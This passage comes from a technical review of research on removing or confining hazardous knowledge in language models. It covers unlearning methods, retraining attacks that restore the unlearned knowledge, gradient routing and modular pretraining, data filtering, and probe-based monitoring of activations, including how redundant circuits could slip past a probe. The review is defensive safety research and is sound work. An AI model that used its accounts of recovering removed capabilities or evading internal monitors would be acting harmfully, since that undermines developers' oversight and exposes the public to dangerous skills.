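The average MMLU score hides losses in subjects closely related to the removed material. After RMU, Zephyr kept most of its ability in college biology and computer science, but its scores on introductory virology and computer security fell sharply. The choice of harmless text probably contributed. RMU worked better with Wikipedia than with harmless biology and computing texts, because training on similar material tended to teach the model what it was meant to forget. RMU could separate dangerous virology from most general knowledge, but not from ordinary virology.

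### Why a low score doesn't show that knowledge is gone

*The WMDP Benchmark* reports two further checks. Probes trained on the unlearned models' activations did only slightly better than chance. An automated search for adversarial prompts, tested on only one prompt from each subject, extracted answers from the original Yi-34B in fewer than 50 steps but failed to do so from the unlearned version in 2,500. The paper still acknowledges that RMU may obscure knowledge more than remove it, since most layers stay unchanged.

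Retraining gives a more direct test. In *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks*, Xiao, Xu and colleagues (2026) used RMU to lower Llama-3.1-8B's score on hacking questions from 57.6% to 28.7%. They then retrained the model on 80% of the material it had unlearned, and it scored 54.6% on the other 20%, which overlapped as little as possible with the rest. Retraining could hardly have taught the model those answers, so most of the knowledge must have survived the unlearning. The harmful answers that Orgad and colleagues pruned came back in much the same way. Information can therefore be hard to decode from a model's activations while the weights still hold most of it.

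Xiao and colleagues trace the problem to the directions in which activations vary most. Unlearning mainly changes these directions, and retraining quickly changes them back. In a simplified analysis, the fraction of the change that retraining reverses along direction k is about

1 − exp(−a·σₖ²·T),

where σₖ² is the variance of the activations along that direction, T is the number of retraining steps and a is a constant. If a·σₖ²·T is 3, retraining reverses 95% of the change. Along a direction with a tenth of the spread, the variance is 100 times smaller and retraining reverses only 3%.

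They therefore removed the high-variance directions before calculating the forget loss. This alone barely helped RMU. When they also used a different forget loss and corrected the gradients in a similar way, the hacking score fell to 25.9%, and retraining raised it only to 31.6%. The MMLU score fell by less than half a point. This is good evidence that developers can make unlearning more durable, at least for multiple-choice questions and an 8-billion-parameter model.

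Low scores can also come from changes that have little to do with knowledge. *Guardrail Baselines for Unlearning in LLMs* (2024) reports that a prompt lowered accuracy on all three WMDP subjects without any change to the model's weights. *Position* (2024), a critique of unlearning tests, replaced one wrong option in harmless questions with "SARS-CoV-2", a term common in the unlearning data. The RMU model's accuracy collapsed, even though the right answer was still listed. The model seems to have learned to malfunction when certain terms appear, which would make it unreliable for a doctor whose question mentions a virus.

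Multiple-choice tests can miss both surviving knowledge and general damage. In *Large Language Model Unlearning Under the Microscope*, Fan, Wang and colleagues (2027) compared twelve methods on Llama-3-8B and had the models answer WMDP questions in their own words. Another model judged whether each answer contained the correct information. The original model's answers did 70% of the time, compared with 16% after RMU and 2% after NPO, a method that trains the model away from its original answers. Both unlearned models scored close to chance on WMDP's multiple-choice questions. However, MMLU accuracy was only 46% after NPO, compared with 60% after RMU, and NPO could leave the model repeating meaningless strings. NPO's lower score on written answers therefore doesn't show that the dangerous knowledge can be separated from the model's other abilities.

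### Whether it helps to know where a model stores knowledge

In *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) tested whether the best way to remove a fact from a model is to change the weights that hold it. They used GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters, and located facts by causal tracing, a form of activation patching. The model first reads a prompt such as "The Space Needle is in the city of" with noise added to the subject, which makes the correct answer, "Seattle", very unlikely. The researcher then restores the original activations in a few neighbouring layers. The more this raises the probability of "Seattle", the more information about the fact those layers carry.

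Hase and colleagues then edited 652 facts, one at a time and at different layers, to make the model give a false answer. At layer 6, where such edits are usually made, the correlation between edit success and the tracing results was −0.13, although edits should have worked best where tracing had located the fact. The choice of layer explained 94.7% of the variation in success, and adding the tracing results raised this only to 94.8%. Edits succeeded at nearly every layer except the last, so there were few failures for tracing to predict. This also means a developer can override a fact by editing any of many layers, including layers where the model doesn't seem to store it.

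Overriding a fact is easier than removing it, because the old answer may still be in the weights. Tests of unlearning have given mixed results on whether it matters which part of the model is changed. *SoK* (2025), a survey of unlearning, describes controlled experiments in which changing randomly chosen regions worked equally well. *CLUE* (2025) reports that, on the WMDP questions, methods that first locate the relevant parts preserve more of the model's other abilities than methods that fine-tune without this step. Both could be right, since location may matter little for suppressing an answer but still matter for limiting side effects.

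None of these experiments could test whether a method had found the right weights, because nobody knew which ones they were. In *LACUNA*, Boglioni, Rousset and colleagues (2026) avoided this problem by choosing the weights themselves. They taught two OLMo models, with 1 and 7 billion parameters, the personal details of 1,200 invented people. They divided the people into six groups and let text about each group change only its own 5% of the eligible weights, chosen at random. This confined the knowledge to known weights that were scattered through the model.

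Existing unlearning methods stopped the models from giving out the details but mostly changed the wrong weights, and attacks brought the details back. When Boglioni and colleagues gave a simple method the correct weights, it erased the details more thoroughly than the best existing methods and held up better against attacks. Knowing where the details were stored therefore helped greatly in removing them lastingly, though a method can score well on tests without knowing this. But the details were separable because of how Boglioni and colleagues trained the models. Facts that a model learns in ordinary training may not have their own weights, in which case even a perfect map would show only how much their weights overlap.

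Researchers can also mean different things by a fact's "location". *Mechanistic Unlearning* (2024) distinguishes the layers where a model looks up a fact from the parts that later extract it for the answer. If a developer disables only the extraction, the fact still reaches the model's activations, and an attacker may find another way to extract it. The paper's hypothesis is that the effect of changing the lookup should last longer. Methods such as causal tracing, which judge a part by its effect on the answer, may pick out either stage. *Storage Is Not Strategy* (2026) treats evidence about location as only one input to the choice of weights, and examines whether that choice should change later in the process.

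### Skills built from other skills

Isolated facts are easier to remove than skills, because a model can lose a fact without losing much else, while skills often depend on other skills. Michaud, Parker-Sartori and Tegmark (2025) studied this dependence in *On the creation of narrow AI*, using small networks trained to compute whether a set of binary digits contained an odd or even number of ones. Four basic tasks each used a separate group of four digits, and a composite task used all sixteen.

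Within 2 billion examples, 27 of 40 networks learned the composite task when training included the basic tasks, but none of the 40 did when training included only the composite task. This is probably because a network with the basic skills can solve four small problems in one layer and combine the results in the next, so it never has to learn the sixteen-digit problem directly.

If language models build dangerous skills in a similar way, a model could easily relearn a dangerous skill after losing only the part that combines the basic skills. Deleting the basic skills too would protect better, but those might include ordinary laboratory biology or reading code. Michaud and colleagues call their task contrived and leave open how far real skills behave this way.

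They also tried to remove skills by pruning. They trained networks on two families of tasks, then deleted the neurons that mattered least to a composite task in the first family, aiming to keep that task and lose its counterpart in the second. Even after they had deleted as many neurons as the first task could tolerate, a little retraining often recovered some of the second skill. How entangled the two skills were depended heavily on the random seed, and in some networks they were separate enough for pruning to work. Networks with the same size, design and training data can therefore differ in how separable their skills are.

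Further training made the skills much easier to separate. Michaud and colleagues trained the network on the wanted task with the penalty

R = Σ_g √(Σ_{i in g} θᵢ²),

where each group g contains all the weights going into and out of one neuron. The penalty adds up the overall strength of every neuron, so it favours switching some neurons off completely over weakening all of them slightly. Afterwards, the researchers could not recover the unwanted skill at any level of pruning. A developer who wants a narrow model could use this approach, since it needs examples only of what the model should keep. For a general-purpose model, that list would be enormous.

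Michaud and colleagues then pruned Llama-3.2-1B to make a small model for Python code. After some retraining, it performed better than a small model trained from scratch on the same amount of data. But deleting parts at random worked about as well as deleting the parts that mattered least for Python. Differences in method may explain why this seems to conflict with the selective code neurons that Armstrong and colleagues found. Armstrong and colleagues switched off the neurons most active on code and did no retraining. Michaud and colleagues deleted parts that seemed unimportant and then retrained the model, which can repair the damage from a poor choice. They also didn't measure what else the pruned model could do, so their experiment provides little evidence about removing a skill rather than keeping one.

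### Whether unlearning gets easier with size

RMU brought all three models in the first table close to chance, but they come from different developers and show no trend with size. Di Gennaro, Shevchenko and Yang (2026), in *Fast Unlearning at Scale via Margin Self-Correction*, ran a better-controlled comparison on Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters. They fine-tuned each model on questions and answers about fictitious authors, then made it unlearn 10% of them. Their method, MASC, goes through each answer token by token and calculates

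m = z(y) − log Σᵥ exp z(v),

where z(y) is the logit of the original next token and the sum covers the model's top few alternatives. Training lowers m wherever the original token is still clearly ahead, and stops once few enough such tokens remain.

Larger models memorized more. From 0.5 to 7 billion parameters, their overlap with the original answers rose by about 100% when the questions kept their original wording and by about 34% when the questions were reworded (power-law exponents of 0.27 and 0.11 in parameter count). After unlearning, the overlap was similar at every size, but larger models scored higher on the material they were meant to keep. The last two rows of the table come from curves fitted to the results, and the fit for the middle row is loose.

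| | 0.5 billion | 7 billion |
|---|---|---|
| Overlap before learning about the authors | 0.20 | 0.43 |
| Overlap after unlearning | 0.39 | 0.41 |
| Score on retained material after unlearning | 0.40 | 0.60 |

Di Gennaro and colleagues conclude that leftover memorization is largely independent of model size. The first row offers some shaky evidence that removal works better in large models. The 7-billion-parameter model's overlap ended up close to its level before the model learned anything about the authors, while the smallest model still had about twice its original overlap. However, fine-tuning also teaches a model how to phrase its answers, which raises overlap whether or not the facts are right.

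Retained scores may also have risen with size because larger models started with higher scores, so the rise doesn't show that unlearning harmed them less. MASC's stopping rule would tend to even out forgetting across sizes, but SimNPO, which lacks that rule, gave the same pattern. More importantly, the models learned these facts during brief fine-tuning at the end of training, whereas knowledge from pretraining has had much longer to become entangled with everything else. The comparison across sizes also didn't include retraining attacks.

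Research on merging models provides similar evidence, with the same limitation. In *What Matters for Model Merging at Scale?*, Yadav and colleagues (2024) combined the weights of models fine-tuned for different tasks and found that merging worked better at larger sizes, up to 64 billion parameters. This suggests that the weight changes behind different skills interfere less with each other in larger models. A developer can also undo a skill by subtracting its weight change, but this requires a copy of the model from before it learned the skill, and a capability that built up throughout pretraining has no single change to subtract.

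### Hacking skills in frontier models

WMDP's cybersecurity questions test whether a model can reason about source code and machine code, interpret network traffic and choose among well-known security tools. Defenders need the same skills. *The WMDP Benchmark* didn't attempt to unlearn chemistry, because it was unclear whether the safety benefit would outweigh the harm to general ability.

Hacking ability can also grow without any training aimed at it. In April 2026, Anthropic wrote that it had not explicitly trained Claude Mythos Preview to find and exploit software flaws. It attributed the ability to general improvements in coding, reasoning and autonomy, which also made the model better at repairing flaws. If that explanation is right, unlearning documents about hacking would probably remove facts about tools and known attacks but leave much of the model's ability to work out new attacks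 by reading code.

*The WMDP Benchmark* proposed that developers give the public an unlearned model and let approved users have the original. Anthropic's arrangement in November 2026 is similar, but the company announced that Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 are the same underlying model. Fable is generally available and has strong safeguards for cybersecurity and biology, while organizations working in those fields can apply to use Mythos. The safeguards restrict use of the capability but don't remove it from the model.

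One would expect this arrangement if hacking were hard to separate from programming, but a company could have other reasons for it. One model is cheaper to train and test than two, and a developer can adjust safeguards outside the model without retraining it. It is also unclear from the arrangement whether Anthropic tried to remove the skill. A skill that came from general training could still rely on some parts of the model that nothing else uses, so its origin doesn't establish how the model implements it. Anthropic could test this by trying to make the model unlearn how to write exploits, then measuring how well it still repairs flaws and how quickly retraining restores the skill.

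## Confining a capability to removable parts during training

Unlearning starts with a model that has already learned the unwanted subject, in whatever weights training happened to use. A developer can intervene earlier, most simply through data filtering, which leaves text about the subject out of the training data. But the developer then has to find nearly all of that text and train a second model for users with a legitimate need for the knowledge. Gradient routing tries to avoid both problems. The model trains on all the text, but text about the unwanted subject changes only a chosen set of weights, which the developer can later delete.

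### Gradient routing

Ordinary training calculates a gradient for every weight and adjusts the weight accordingly. Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues (2024), in *Gradient Routing*, proposed blocking some of these gradients, depending on what the text is about. If a is a neuron's activation, the layer passes on

m·a + (1 − m)·stop(a),

where m is the mask, here 0 or 1, and stop(a) has the same value as a but lets no gradient through. The sum equals a whatever the mask is, so masking doesn't change the model's prediction. It changes only which neurons learn from the text.

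Suppose a layer has 100 neurons and the developer reserves five for virology. When the model trains on a virology paper, m is 1 for those five and 0 for the other 95. All 100 neurons help predict the paper's next word, but training updates only the five. On other text, m is 1 for every neuron. Deleting the five after training should then remove the model's knowledge of virology and little else.

Deleting the reserved parts can also damage unrelated abilities. In a model with 0.7 billion parameters, Cloud and colleagues reserved 80 neurons in each of the first eight layers for 20 tokens, such as "virus", "PCR" and "vaccine". Deleting these neurons raised the loss by 1.69 on biosecurity text and by 1.94 on ordinary web text, so they clearly did much more than virology. The effect became selective only after a short round of further training on web text, which repaired most of the general damage.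 When the researchers then tried to restore the virology by training on two biosecurity documents, the loss on that subject stayed 0.18 above its original level, compared with 0.03 for web text.

### Absorption

Gradient routing has its main advantage over filtering when some labels are missing. Cloud and colleagues trained a model with 28 million parameters on children's stories and tried to remove its ability to predict stories that mention forests, trees or woodland, which made up 20% of the data. When every such story had a label, filtering held up best against retraining, and gradient routing did about as well as RMU, the unlearning method that scrambles activations on the unwanted subject. When some labels were missing, gradient routing removed the subject better than either. Gradient routing also made the model worse at predicting the other stories, and routing more text did more damage.

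Filtering fails on unlabelled stories because the model learns from them like any other text. Gradient routing doesn't mask these stories either, but it still works, which Cloud and colleagues explain by absorption. Labelled stories first create features for forests in the reserved neurons. Those neurons are also active on unlabelled stories, where their features already help predict the text. This leaves little error for the other neurons to correct, so training does little to teach them the same features. Saxe and colleagues' race between pathways works in much the same way.

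Absorption can also extend to related subjects. In another model, Cloud and colleagues routed only the token "California" to one dimension of the residual stream. After training, the tokens most closely aligned with that dimension also included "Oregon", "Texas" and "Sacramento", which they had not routed. The effect disappeared in DEMix, an older design that handles the unwanted subject and everything else in separate modules, with only one active at a time. This fits the explanation, since a module can't reduce the error on a text while it is switched off.

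### Selective gradient masking

*Beyond Data Filtering* (Shilov, Cloud and colleagues, 2025) changed where the mask applies. Blocking a gradient at a neuron's activation also stops it from reaching earlier layers, while the weights leading out of the neuron can still learn. The paper's method, selective gradient masking, instead calculates all the gradients normally and then sets the unwanted ones to zero, weight by weight. The developer reserves a few attention heads and neurons in every layer as the removable part and sorts the training text into three groups.

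| Training text | Parts that make the prediction | Weights that learn |
|---|---|---|
| Labelled as the unwanted subject | Whole model | Removable weights only |
| Labelled as something else | Everything except the removable part | All other weights |
| Unlabelled | Whole model | All weights |

On text labelled as being about other subjects, the model has to work without the removable part, which prepares it for that part's deletion. The unlabelled group can be large, and in one test it contained 90% of the text on other subjects. After training, the developer deletes the removable part by setting its weights to zero.

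To test how well absorption works, Shilov and colleagues trained a model with 64 million parameters on children's stories in English and Spanish, with Spanish as the unwanted subject. In each layer, the removable part was one of 32 attention heads and 64 of 2,048 neurons. They left 20% of the Spanish text (144 million tokens) unlabelled and measured how much of it the model learned outside the removable part.

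They answered this by training ordinary models on all the English text plus different amounts of Spanish, which gave a curve from the number of Spanish tokens to the loss on Spanish. After deletion, the masked model predicted Spanish about as well as an ordinary model that had seen 965,000 Spanish tokens. Leakage is the ratio of the two amounts:

leakage = 965,000 / 144,000,000 ≈ 0.007, or 0.7%.

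Filtering has a leakage of 100% by definition, because a model learns normally from every Spanish token that the filter misses.

Leakage fell as models grew from 8 million to 64 million parameters, regardless of the share of labels missing. In the largest model, it stayed between 0.5% and 2% with up to 40% of the Spanish unlabelled. This is encouraging, but the training data grew along with the models, and the removable part kept the same number of heads and neurons per layer, so it became a smaller share of the network. Spanish is also an easy case because it shares few tokens with English, and Armstrong and colleagues found that languages separate much more cleanly than academic subjects do.

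Shilov and colleagues also tested for absorption directly by turning off all masking in a trained model and measuring the gradients from each language. In the removable weights, Spanish text produced much larger gradients than English did, relative to the size of the weights. In the other weights, the two languages produced gradients of similar size, which is hard to reconcile with how little Spanish leaked into them. The researchers suggest that the direction of these updates matters as well as their size. The test therefore supports part of the explanation but doesn't show why the remaining weights learn so little Spanish.

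### Removing biology from Wikipedia

A more realistic test used 3.7 billion tokens of English Wikipedia and a model with 254 million parameters. An automatic classifier labelled each article by topic, and biology articles made up 3.7% of the tokens. Shilov and colleagues compared masking with a weak filter, which removed the biology articles, and a strict one, which also removed articles on medicine, chemistry and the environment. For each result, they calculated how much less computation an ordinary model would have needed to reach the same loss.

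| Method | Biology | Medicine, chemistry and environment | General knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak filter | 95% less | 7% less | 10% more |
| Strict filter | 96% less | 67% less | 15% more |
| Selective gradient masking | 99% less | 38% less | 5% less |

Both filters improved general knowledge because the saved computation went to training on other text. Masking removed the most biology, probably because articles on medicine and chemistry contain biology that the weak filter left in. But it also removed far more knowledge of these neighbouring subjects than the weak filter did. Biology could be separated from history and geography, but only partly from medicine.

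The removal was hard to reverse. When the researchers retrained the model on biology, it took 350 steps to match an ordinary model, the same number as a strictly filtered model. A weakly filtered model took 325 steps, and a model treated with RMU took 50. Each step used about 260,000 tokens of biology, so undoing the masking took about 92 million tokens, roughly two thirds of the amount in the original training data. However, the masked model's loss fell faster at first than that of a weakly filtered model of similar general ability, so some of the biology may have been only superficially removed.

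Strong confinement also weakens the capability, even before the removable part is deleted. The full model knew so little biology that an ordinary one could have matched it with 85% less computation, so a vetted biologist would gain little from using it. Shilov and colleagues then enlarged the removable part and let biology text update some of the shared weights. With these changes, the figure was 30% before deletion and 88% after. A developer who wants both a capable version and a restricted one therefore has to accept weaker isolation.

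### Auxiliary modules

Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, extended the idea to several subjects in one model. Their method, gradient-routed auxiliary modules (GRAM), adds a small extra MLP for each subject beside the main MLP in every layer. The combined output is

h = core(x) + Σᵢ mᵢ·Eᵢ(x),

where Eᵢ is the module for subject i, and mᵢ is 1 if the module is on and 0 if it is off. During training, the text's label sets these switches, whereas a mixture-of-experts model learns its own routing.

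On virology text, the core and the virology module make predictions together. The module learns from every batch, while the rest of the model learns from only a fraction of them, set by the developer. On general text, the core always learns, and training occasionally includes a randomly chosen module so that the core learns to work with or without one.

Roland and colleagues report results as compute ratios. They record how the loss of an ordinary model, trained on all the data, falls during training. If s(ℓ) is the number of steps that this model takes to reach loss ℓ, then

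compute ratio = s(loss of the altered model) / s(final loss of the ordinary model).

If the ordinary model trains for 10,000 steps, and the altered model predicts virology as well as the ordinary one did after 4,000, the altered model's ratio for virology is 0.4. A ratio of 1 means that the altered model predicts virology as well as the fully trained ordinary model.

The models in the table have 26 million parameters and were trained on children's stories with four removable topics, such as alien encounters. MaxEnt is an unlearning method that trains a finished model to be as uncertain as possible about the unwanted text.

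| Method | General topics | Topics kept | Topics removed | Removed topics after retraining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRAM | 0.94 | 0.95 | 0.77 | 0.86 |
| Separate filtered models | 0.96 | 0.96 | 0.78 | 0.87 |
| MaxEnt | 0.96 | 0.93 | 0.84 | 0.98 |

One GRAM model closely matched five separate filtered models. The filtered models still scored 0.78 on topics absent from their training data, because most of what helps predict a story about aliens also helps predict any other children's story.

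The developer can tune how strictly GRAM isolates a topic. In the same small models, when the shared weights never learned from the four topics, the ratio was 0.88 with a topic's module on and 0.69 with it off. When the shared weights always learned from them, the ratios were 1.04 and 0.89. Letting the shared weights learn from a topic makes the model better at it, but the model also keeps more of that ability when the module is removed.

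Roland and colleagues then trained models with 800 million parameters on 16 billion tokens of general text, plus about 40 million tokens for each of four subjects: virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and the programming language Lisp. Removal again worked about as well as filtering and was about as resistant to retraining, whereas retraining mostly reversed the effects of MaxEnt. The modules could also work together, so one model offers 16 combinations of subjects. Training a filtered model first and then adding a small adapter for each subject worked about as well, but not when the researchers switched on several adapters at once.

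### Why larger models fall further behind

Roland and colleagues compared models ranging from 50 million to 5 billion parameters. The training data grew with the models, and the four special subjects together always added 1% to the general text. The researchers kept virology and removed the other three subjects. At every size, general and virology performance stayed close to that of an ordinary model, while the compute ratio on the removed subjects fell as models grew. Filtered models showed the same trend.

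The researchers suspect that small models improve on any subject mainly by learning general features of language, which they can pick up from other text. Larger models have already learned these features, so more of their improvement on nuclear physics has to come from text about nuclear physics, and removing that text reduces their performance on the subject more.

These ratios compare each model with an ordinary one of the same size. Roland and colleagues point out that, in absolute terms, the larger models are still better at the removed subjects. Suppose the ratio is 0.7 at 50 million parameters and 0.4 at 5 billion (both figures are invented). The larger model used about 10,000 times as much computation in training, so 40% of that computation still takes it far beyond the smaller model's final level. This matters for safety because what a malicious user can do depends on how much the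 model knows. If a capability becomes dangerous at some fixed level, a large model could exceed that level even with the module deleted, although the deletion took away a larger share of what it could have learned.

The apparent gain in resistance to retraining should also be read cautiously. The simulated attacker had about half a million tokens per subject at every model size, while the training data grew roughly a hundredfold, so the attack shrank relative to what the model had missed. The two largest sizes had only one training run each. At 5 billion parameters, the researchers changed how GRAM combines gradients from different batches, which made the model unusually good at the subject it kept.

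### Training with half the labels missing

Developers rarely know what every training document is about, so Roland and colleagues removed half the labels at random and trained models with 400 million parameters. GRAM used the unlabelled text to train the core and all the modules together, while the filter treated it as general text.

After removal, GRAM's compute ratio on the unwanted subjects was 0.60, compared with 0.85 for filtering. Its ratio on general text was 0.96, slightly below filtering's 0.99. Absorption could explain the difference, but the researchers haven't tested this directly. To get good results, they also had to shrink each module from 10% of the size of an ordinary model's MLP to about 1%.

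Real labels would not go missing at random, because a classifier is more likely to miss a document with unusual vocabulary, or a dangerous passage in a document about something else. Such text may have less in common with the labelled examples that train the module, so the module might absorb less of it. Roland and colleagues list this as an open question.

### Filtering single tokens

Filtering can be much more precise than removing whole documents. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, trained models with 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters on web text and tried to remove medicine while keeping biology. Their classifier judged each token in context, since "virus" can belong to medicine or computer security. In one version, the model could read medical tokens but never learned to predict them. In a stricter version, a placeholder replaced those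 tokens.

Filtering became more effective as models grew larger. An unfiltered model would have needed only about 1/7,000 of the computation to match the medical loss of the strictly filtered 1.8-billion-parameter model, and about 1/30 to match that of the document-filtered one. These ratios aren't comparable with GRAM's, because Rathi and Radford compared each model with unfiltered models of different sizes, while Roland and colleagues compared theirs with earlier stages of a single training run.

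After learning to answer multiple-choice questions, the filtered models scored around chance on two medical exams. They did slightly worse than unfiltered models on biology and no worse on subjects less related to medicine. Even so, a probe could distinguish medical tokens from others almost as well in the filtered models as in an unfiltered one, and the difference shrank as the models got larger.

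The precision of filtering depends on the classifier that selects which text to remove. When Rathi and Radford flipped some of its decisions at random, even a small rise in the error rate made filtering much less effective. In large enough models, setting the classifier to remove more text compensated for its poor accuracy but also reduced general ability somewhat.

### Suppression without a chosen location

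All of these methods control what a model learns from, and gradient routing also controls where. Glarou and Jaggi (2026), in *DETER*, instead trained models to be bad at medicine while they were learning everything else. They first filtered out the most medical documents, amounting to 20% of the tokens. Then, after every 50 ordinary training steps, they took one step in the opposite direction on some of the removed documents. In its simplest form, the opposing step is

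θ → θ + c·η·∇L_medical,

where θ stands for all the weights, η is the ordinary learning rate and c sets the strength. An ordinary step subtracts the gradient to lower the loss, so adding it raises the loss on medical text. No part of the network is reserved for medicine.

Glarou and Jaggi tested how well the suppression lasted by retraining each model on medical papers until it predicted them as well as an unfiltered model of the same size. The table shows how many million tokens this took.

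| Parameters | Document filtering | Token filtering | RMU after filtering | DETER |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 113 million | 0.13 | 0.16 | 0.17 | 0.39 |
| 224 million | 0.12 | 0.18 | 0.17 | 0.47 |
| 521 million | 0.12 | 0.18 | 0.16 | 1.58 |
| 1.03 billion | 0.10 | 0.23 | 0.15 | 2.09 |

DETER's advantage over document filtering grew from 3 times to 20 times. Its effect on general text was small. At the largest size, DETER raised the loss on medical questions by 4.09 relative to an unfiltered model. It raised the loss on biology questions by 0.59, compared with 0.44 for filtering alone. The researchers trained each model only once, and they used a weaker setting for DETER at the largest size, so the exact shape of the trend is uncertain.

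The advantage is large only in relative terms. Two million tokens is about 0.01% of the tokens used to pretrain the largest model, and every model eventually regained the lost ability. Token counts from different studies can't be compared directly. Weak filtering withstood 85 million tokens of retraining in the Wikipedia test, but document filtering withstood only about 0.1 million in Glarou and Jaggi's study. One likely reason is that Glarou and Jaggi searched for the attacker's best learning rate. Their unfiltered models had also learned medicine from web pages, so a little training on medical papers may have been enough for the filtered models to match them.

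These results suggest that a removal can be fairly durable without being modular. DETER didn't assign medical knowledge to a separate part of the model, and the researchers didn't examine whether it ended up in one. Most of the medical text was missing from ordinary training, so the models may have had little medical knowledge to locate.

### How RMU compares as models grow

The two studies that tested RMU at several model sizes ranked it differently against document filtering. In Glarou and Jaggi's tests, RMU withstood 1.3 to 1.5 times as much retraining as document filtering, and this ratio changed little with model size. Over the same sizes, DETER's advantage over RMU grew from about 2 times to 14 times. Rathi and Radford found RMU weaker than document filtering, and at 1.8 billion parameters it withstood one thirteenth as much retraining as strict token filtering. Glarou and Jaggi applied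 RMU to models they had already filtered, while Rathi and Radford tested it as an alternative to filtering, so the results conflict less than they seem to.

Rathi and Radford also found that, as models grew, an attacker could restore the medical ability with a smaller share of the original training computation, whichever method the developer had used. This share fell fastest for RMU. In larger models, filtering can therefore leave a larger gap before retraining and still take relatively less computation to undo. Roland and colleagues found growing resistance because they fixed the attacker's data and measured how much ability returned, whereas Rathi and Radford measured how much data a full recovery took.

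### What scale does and what designers impose

In selective gradient masking and GRAM, the developer chooses the removable weights before training begins. These methods' success in larger models shows that a larger network can learn within an imposed division with little loss of general ability, but not that it would create the division by itself. The ordinary models in these studies served as baselines, and nobody searched them for parts specific to biology or nuclear physics.

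GRAM's trend with size may have little to do with modules. Filtered models have no special modules, yet they fell behind ordinary models at nearly the same rate. With both methods, the weights left in use learn little or nothing from the unwanted text. The trend therefore seems to reflect how much of a subject a model can learn from other text, and larger models depend more on the subject's own text to improve further. That makes knowledge easier to withhold, relative to what a full model would know, but it is only weak evidence about how an ordinary model arranges the knowledge it has learned.

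The fall in leakage is better evidence that size affects the network itself, because nothing forces what the network learns from unlabelled text into the removable weights. The fall still depends on the labelled text having first created the right features in those weights. A larger network might separate such features from the rest more easily, but the existing experiments also changed the amount of data and the relative size of the removable part. To isolate the effect of size, researchers would have to hold both fixed and repeat the test with a subject that shares its vocabulary with ordinary text.

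In their work on DETER, Glarou and Jaggi suggest that early in training a model may not yet represent medicine separately from other subjects, so suppressing it damages features they share. They also suggest that larger models may separate the subjects sooner, in which case larger models should gain less from delaying the suppression. Suppressing from the beginning gave 83% of the resistance of starting 60% of the way through training at 113 million parameters, 60% at 224 million, and 85% at 521 million, so resistance alone shows no steady trend. In the largest model, though not in the two smaller ones, early suppression damaged general question answering less than late suppression did, which fits the suggestion somewhat better.

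### From proxy subjects to dangerous capabilities

None of these experiments removed a dangerous capability. They used Spanish, medicine and academic papers as substitutes, since the models were too small to do much that is dangerous. The largest had 5 billion parameters, and most were far smaller, because the researchers had to train every model from scratch.

The choice of substitute matters most for hacking. GRAM's cybersecurity module learned from academic papers on security, networks and operating systems, while nearly all the computer code went to the core. Deleting the module should remove the knowledge gained from those papers but, as with unlearning, probably not the ability to find flaws by reading code. If a developer sent more code to the module, deleting the module would also remove more legitimate programming ability. Anthropic's *An off switch for dual-use knowledge in AI models*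 describes this kind of entanglement as a deeper open problem, which filtering shares.

Most of the tests also measured how well models predict text, which may reflect knowledge more than skill. When Roland and colleagues examined single sentences, removing a module mainly raised the loss on specialist words, such as "fission" and "scission" in a sentence about nuclear physics. A model that can no longer predict these words has lost some knowledge of the field. These measurements don't show whether it could still solve a practical problem in that field if given a textbook.

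Nobody has yet tested whether GRAM still works after a model is trained to follow instructions. That training could spread a capability beyond its module or make the core depend on modules the developer plans to remove. Filtering still worked in at least a small version of this test, where Rathi and Radford's filtered models stayed near chance on medical exams after further training. Anthropic, which collaborated on GRAM, has not used it in any production model and is not sure it ever will.

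A capable model might also recover removed knowledge without retraining, by finding it in a search, reading it in the user's prompt or working it out from what it still knows. Shilov and colleagues expect their method to be vulnerable when users supply the missing information. Rathi and Radford warn that the trend with size could reverse if large enough models can learn a dangerous subject from the few examples that a filter misses or from a handful of search results. In an online discussion of the work by Roland and colleagues, one commenter argued that removal would still help, because a model that must first read large amounts of virology needs more computation and gives the developer a chance to notice. The developer has that chance only while it runs the model, because once the weights are public, users can supply any documents they like without being monitored.

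## What reuse and specialization mean for monitoring a model's internals

A developer who runs a model can leave a harmful capability in place and watch for its use. Probes do this with little extra compute because they read activations the model has already produced to answer the request.

### What a linear probe reads

The simplest kind, a linear probe, turns a list of activations into a score between 0 and 1:

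p = σ(w·x + b), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^−z).

Here x holds the activations for one token, w holds a weight for each activation, and b is a constant. Training adjusts w and b so that p is close to 1 for harmful examples and close to 0 for harmless ones. The monitor raises an alert when p passes a threshold that the developer chooses.

The invented example below uses two neurons, with w = (3, −3) and b = −6.

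| Request | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 | w·x + b | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bake a cake | 0 | 0 | −6 | 0.002 |
| Repair a software flaw | 3 | 2 | −3 | 0.05 |
| Exploit a software flaw | 4 | 1 | 3 | 0.95 |

Both neurons respond to both software requests, so neither is specific to attacks, but the relative strength of their responses distinguishes the requests. A probe therefore works only if the harmful activity is decodable, but the model doesn't need a dedicated mechanism for that activity. In the same way, Armstrong and colleagues' probes could identify academic subjects that had no selective neurons.

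*Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use* (Cunningham, Peng and colleagues) found that linear probes performed about as well as a separate classifier 2% of the size of the monitored model. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) estimates that a probe on every layer of a 27-billion-parameter model needs about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token, compared with about 8 billion for a separate 4-billion-parameter classifier.

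### What dedicated and shared parts would predict

If larger models develop dedicated parts for harmful capabilities, a developer could monitor those parts and get few false alarms. This would work best for knowledge with little legitimate use, such as detailed facts about one toxin. A part dedicated to writing exploits would still cause false alarms, because it would also become active when someone hired to test a company's security uses the model to write an exploit.

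A single shared part is a poor indicator of harmful use because it is also active during legitimate work. A probe can partly compensate by combining the activity of many shared parts, as in the example above, but only if the combined activity differs between harmful and harmless use.

Redundant pathways create a different risk, because the model could carry out the activity without using the part being watched. If a model has interchangeable circuits like those Makou and colleagues describe, a monitor tied to one circuit could miss the same skill running through another. A probe on the residual stream should be less exposed to this problem, because every route writes to that stream. Cunningham and colleagues found that probes worked best when they read all the layers. That would be consistent with a signal spread through the model, although each added layer also gives the probe more weights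 to train.

### Why false alarms matter so much

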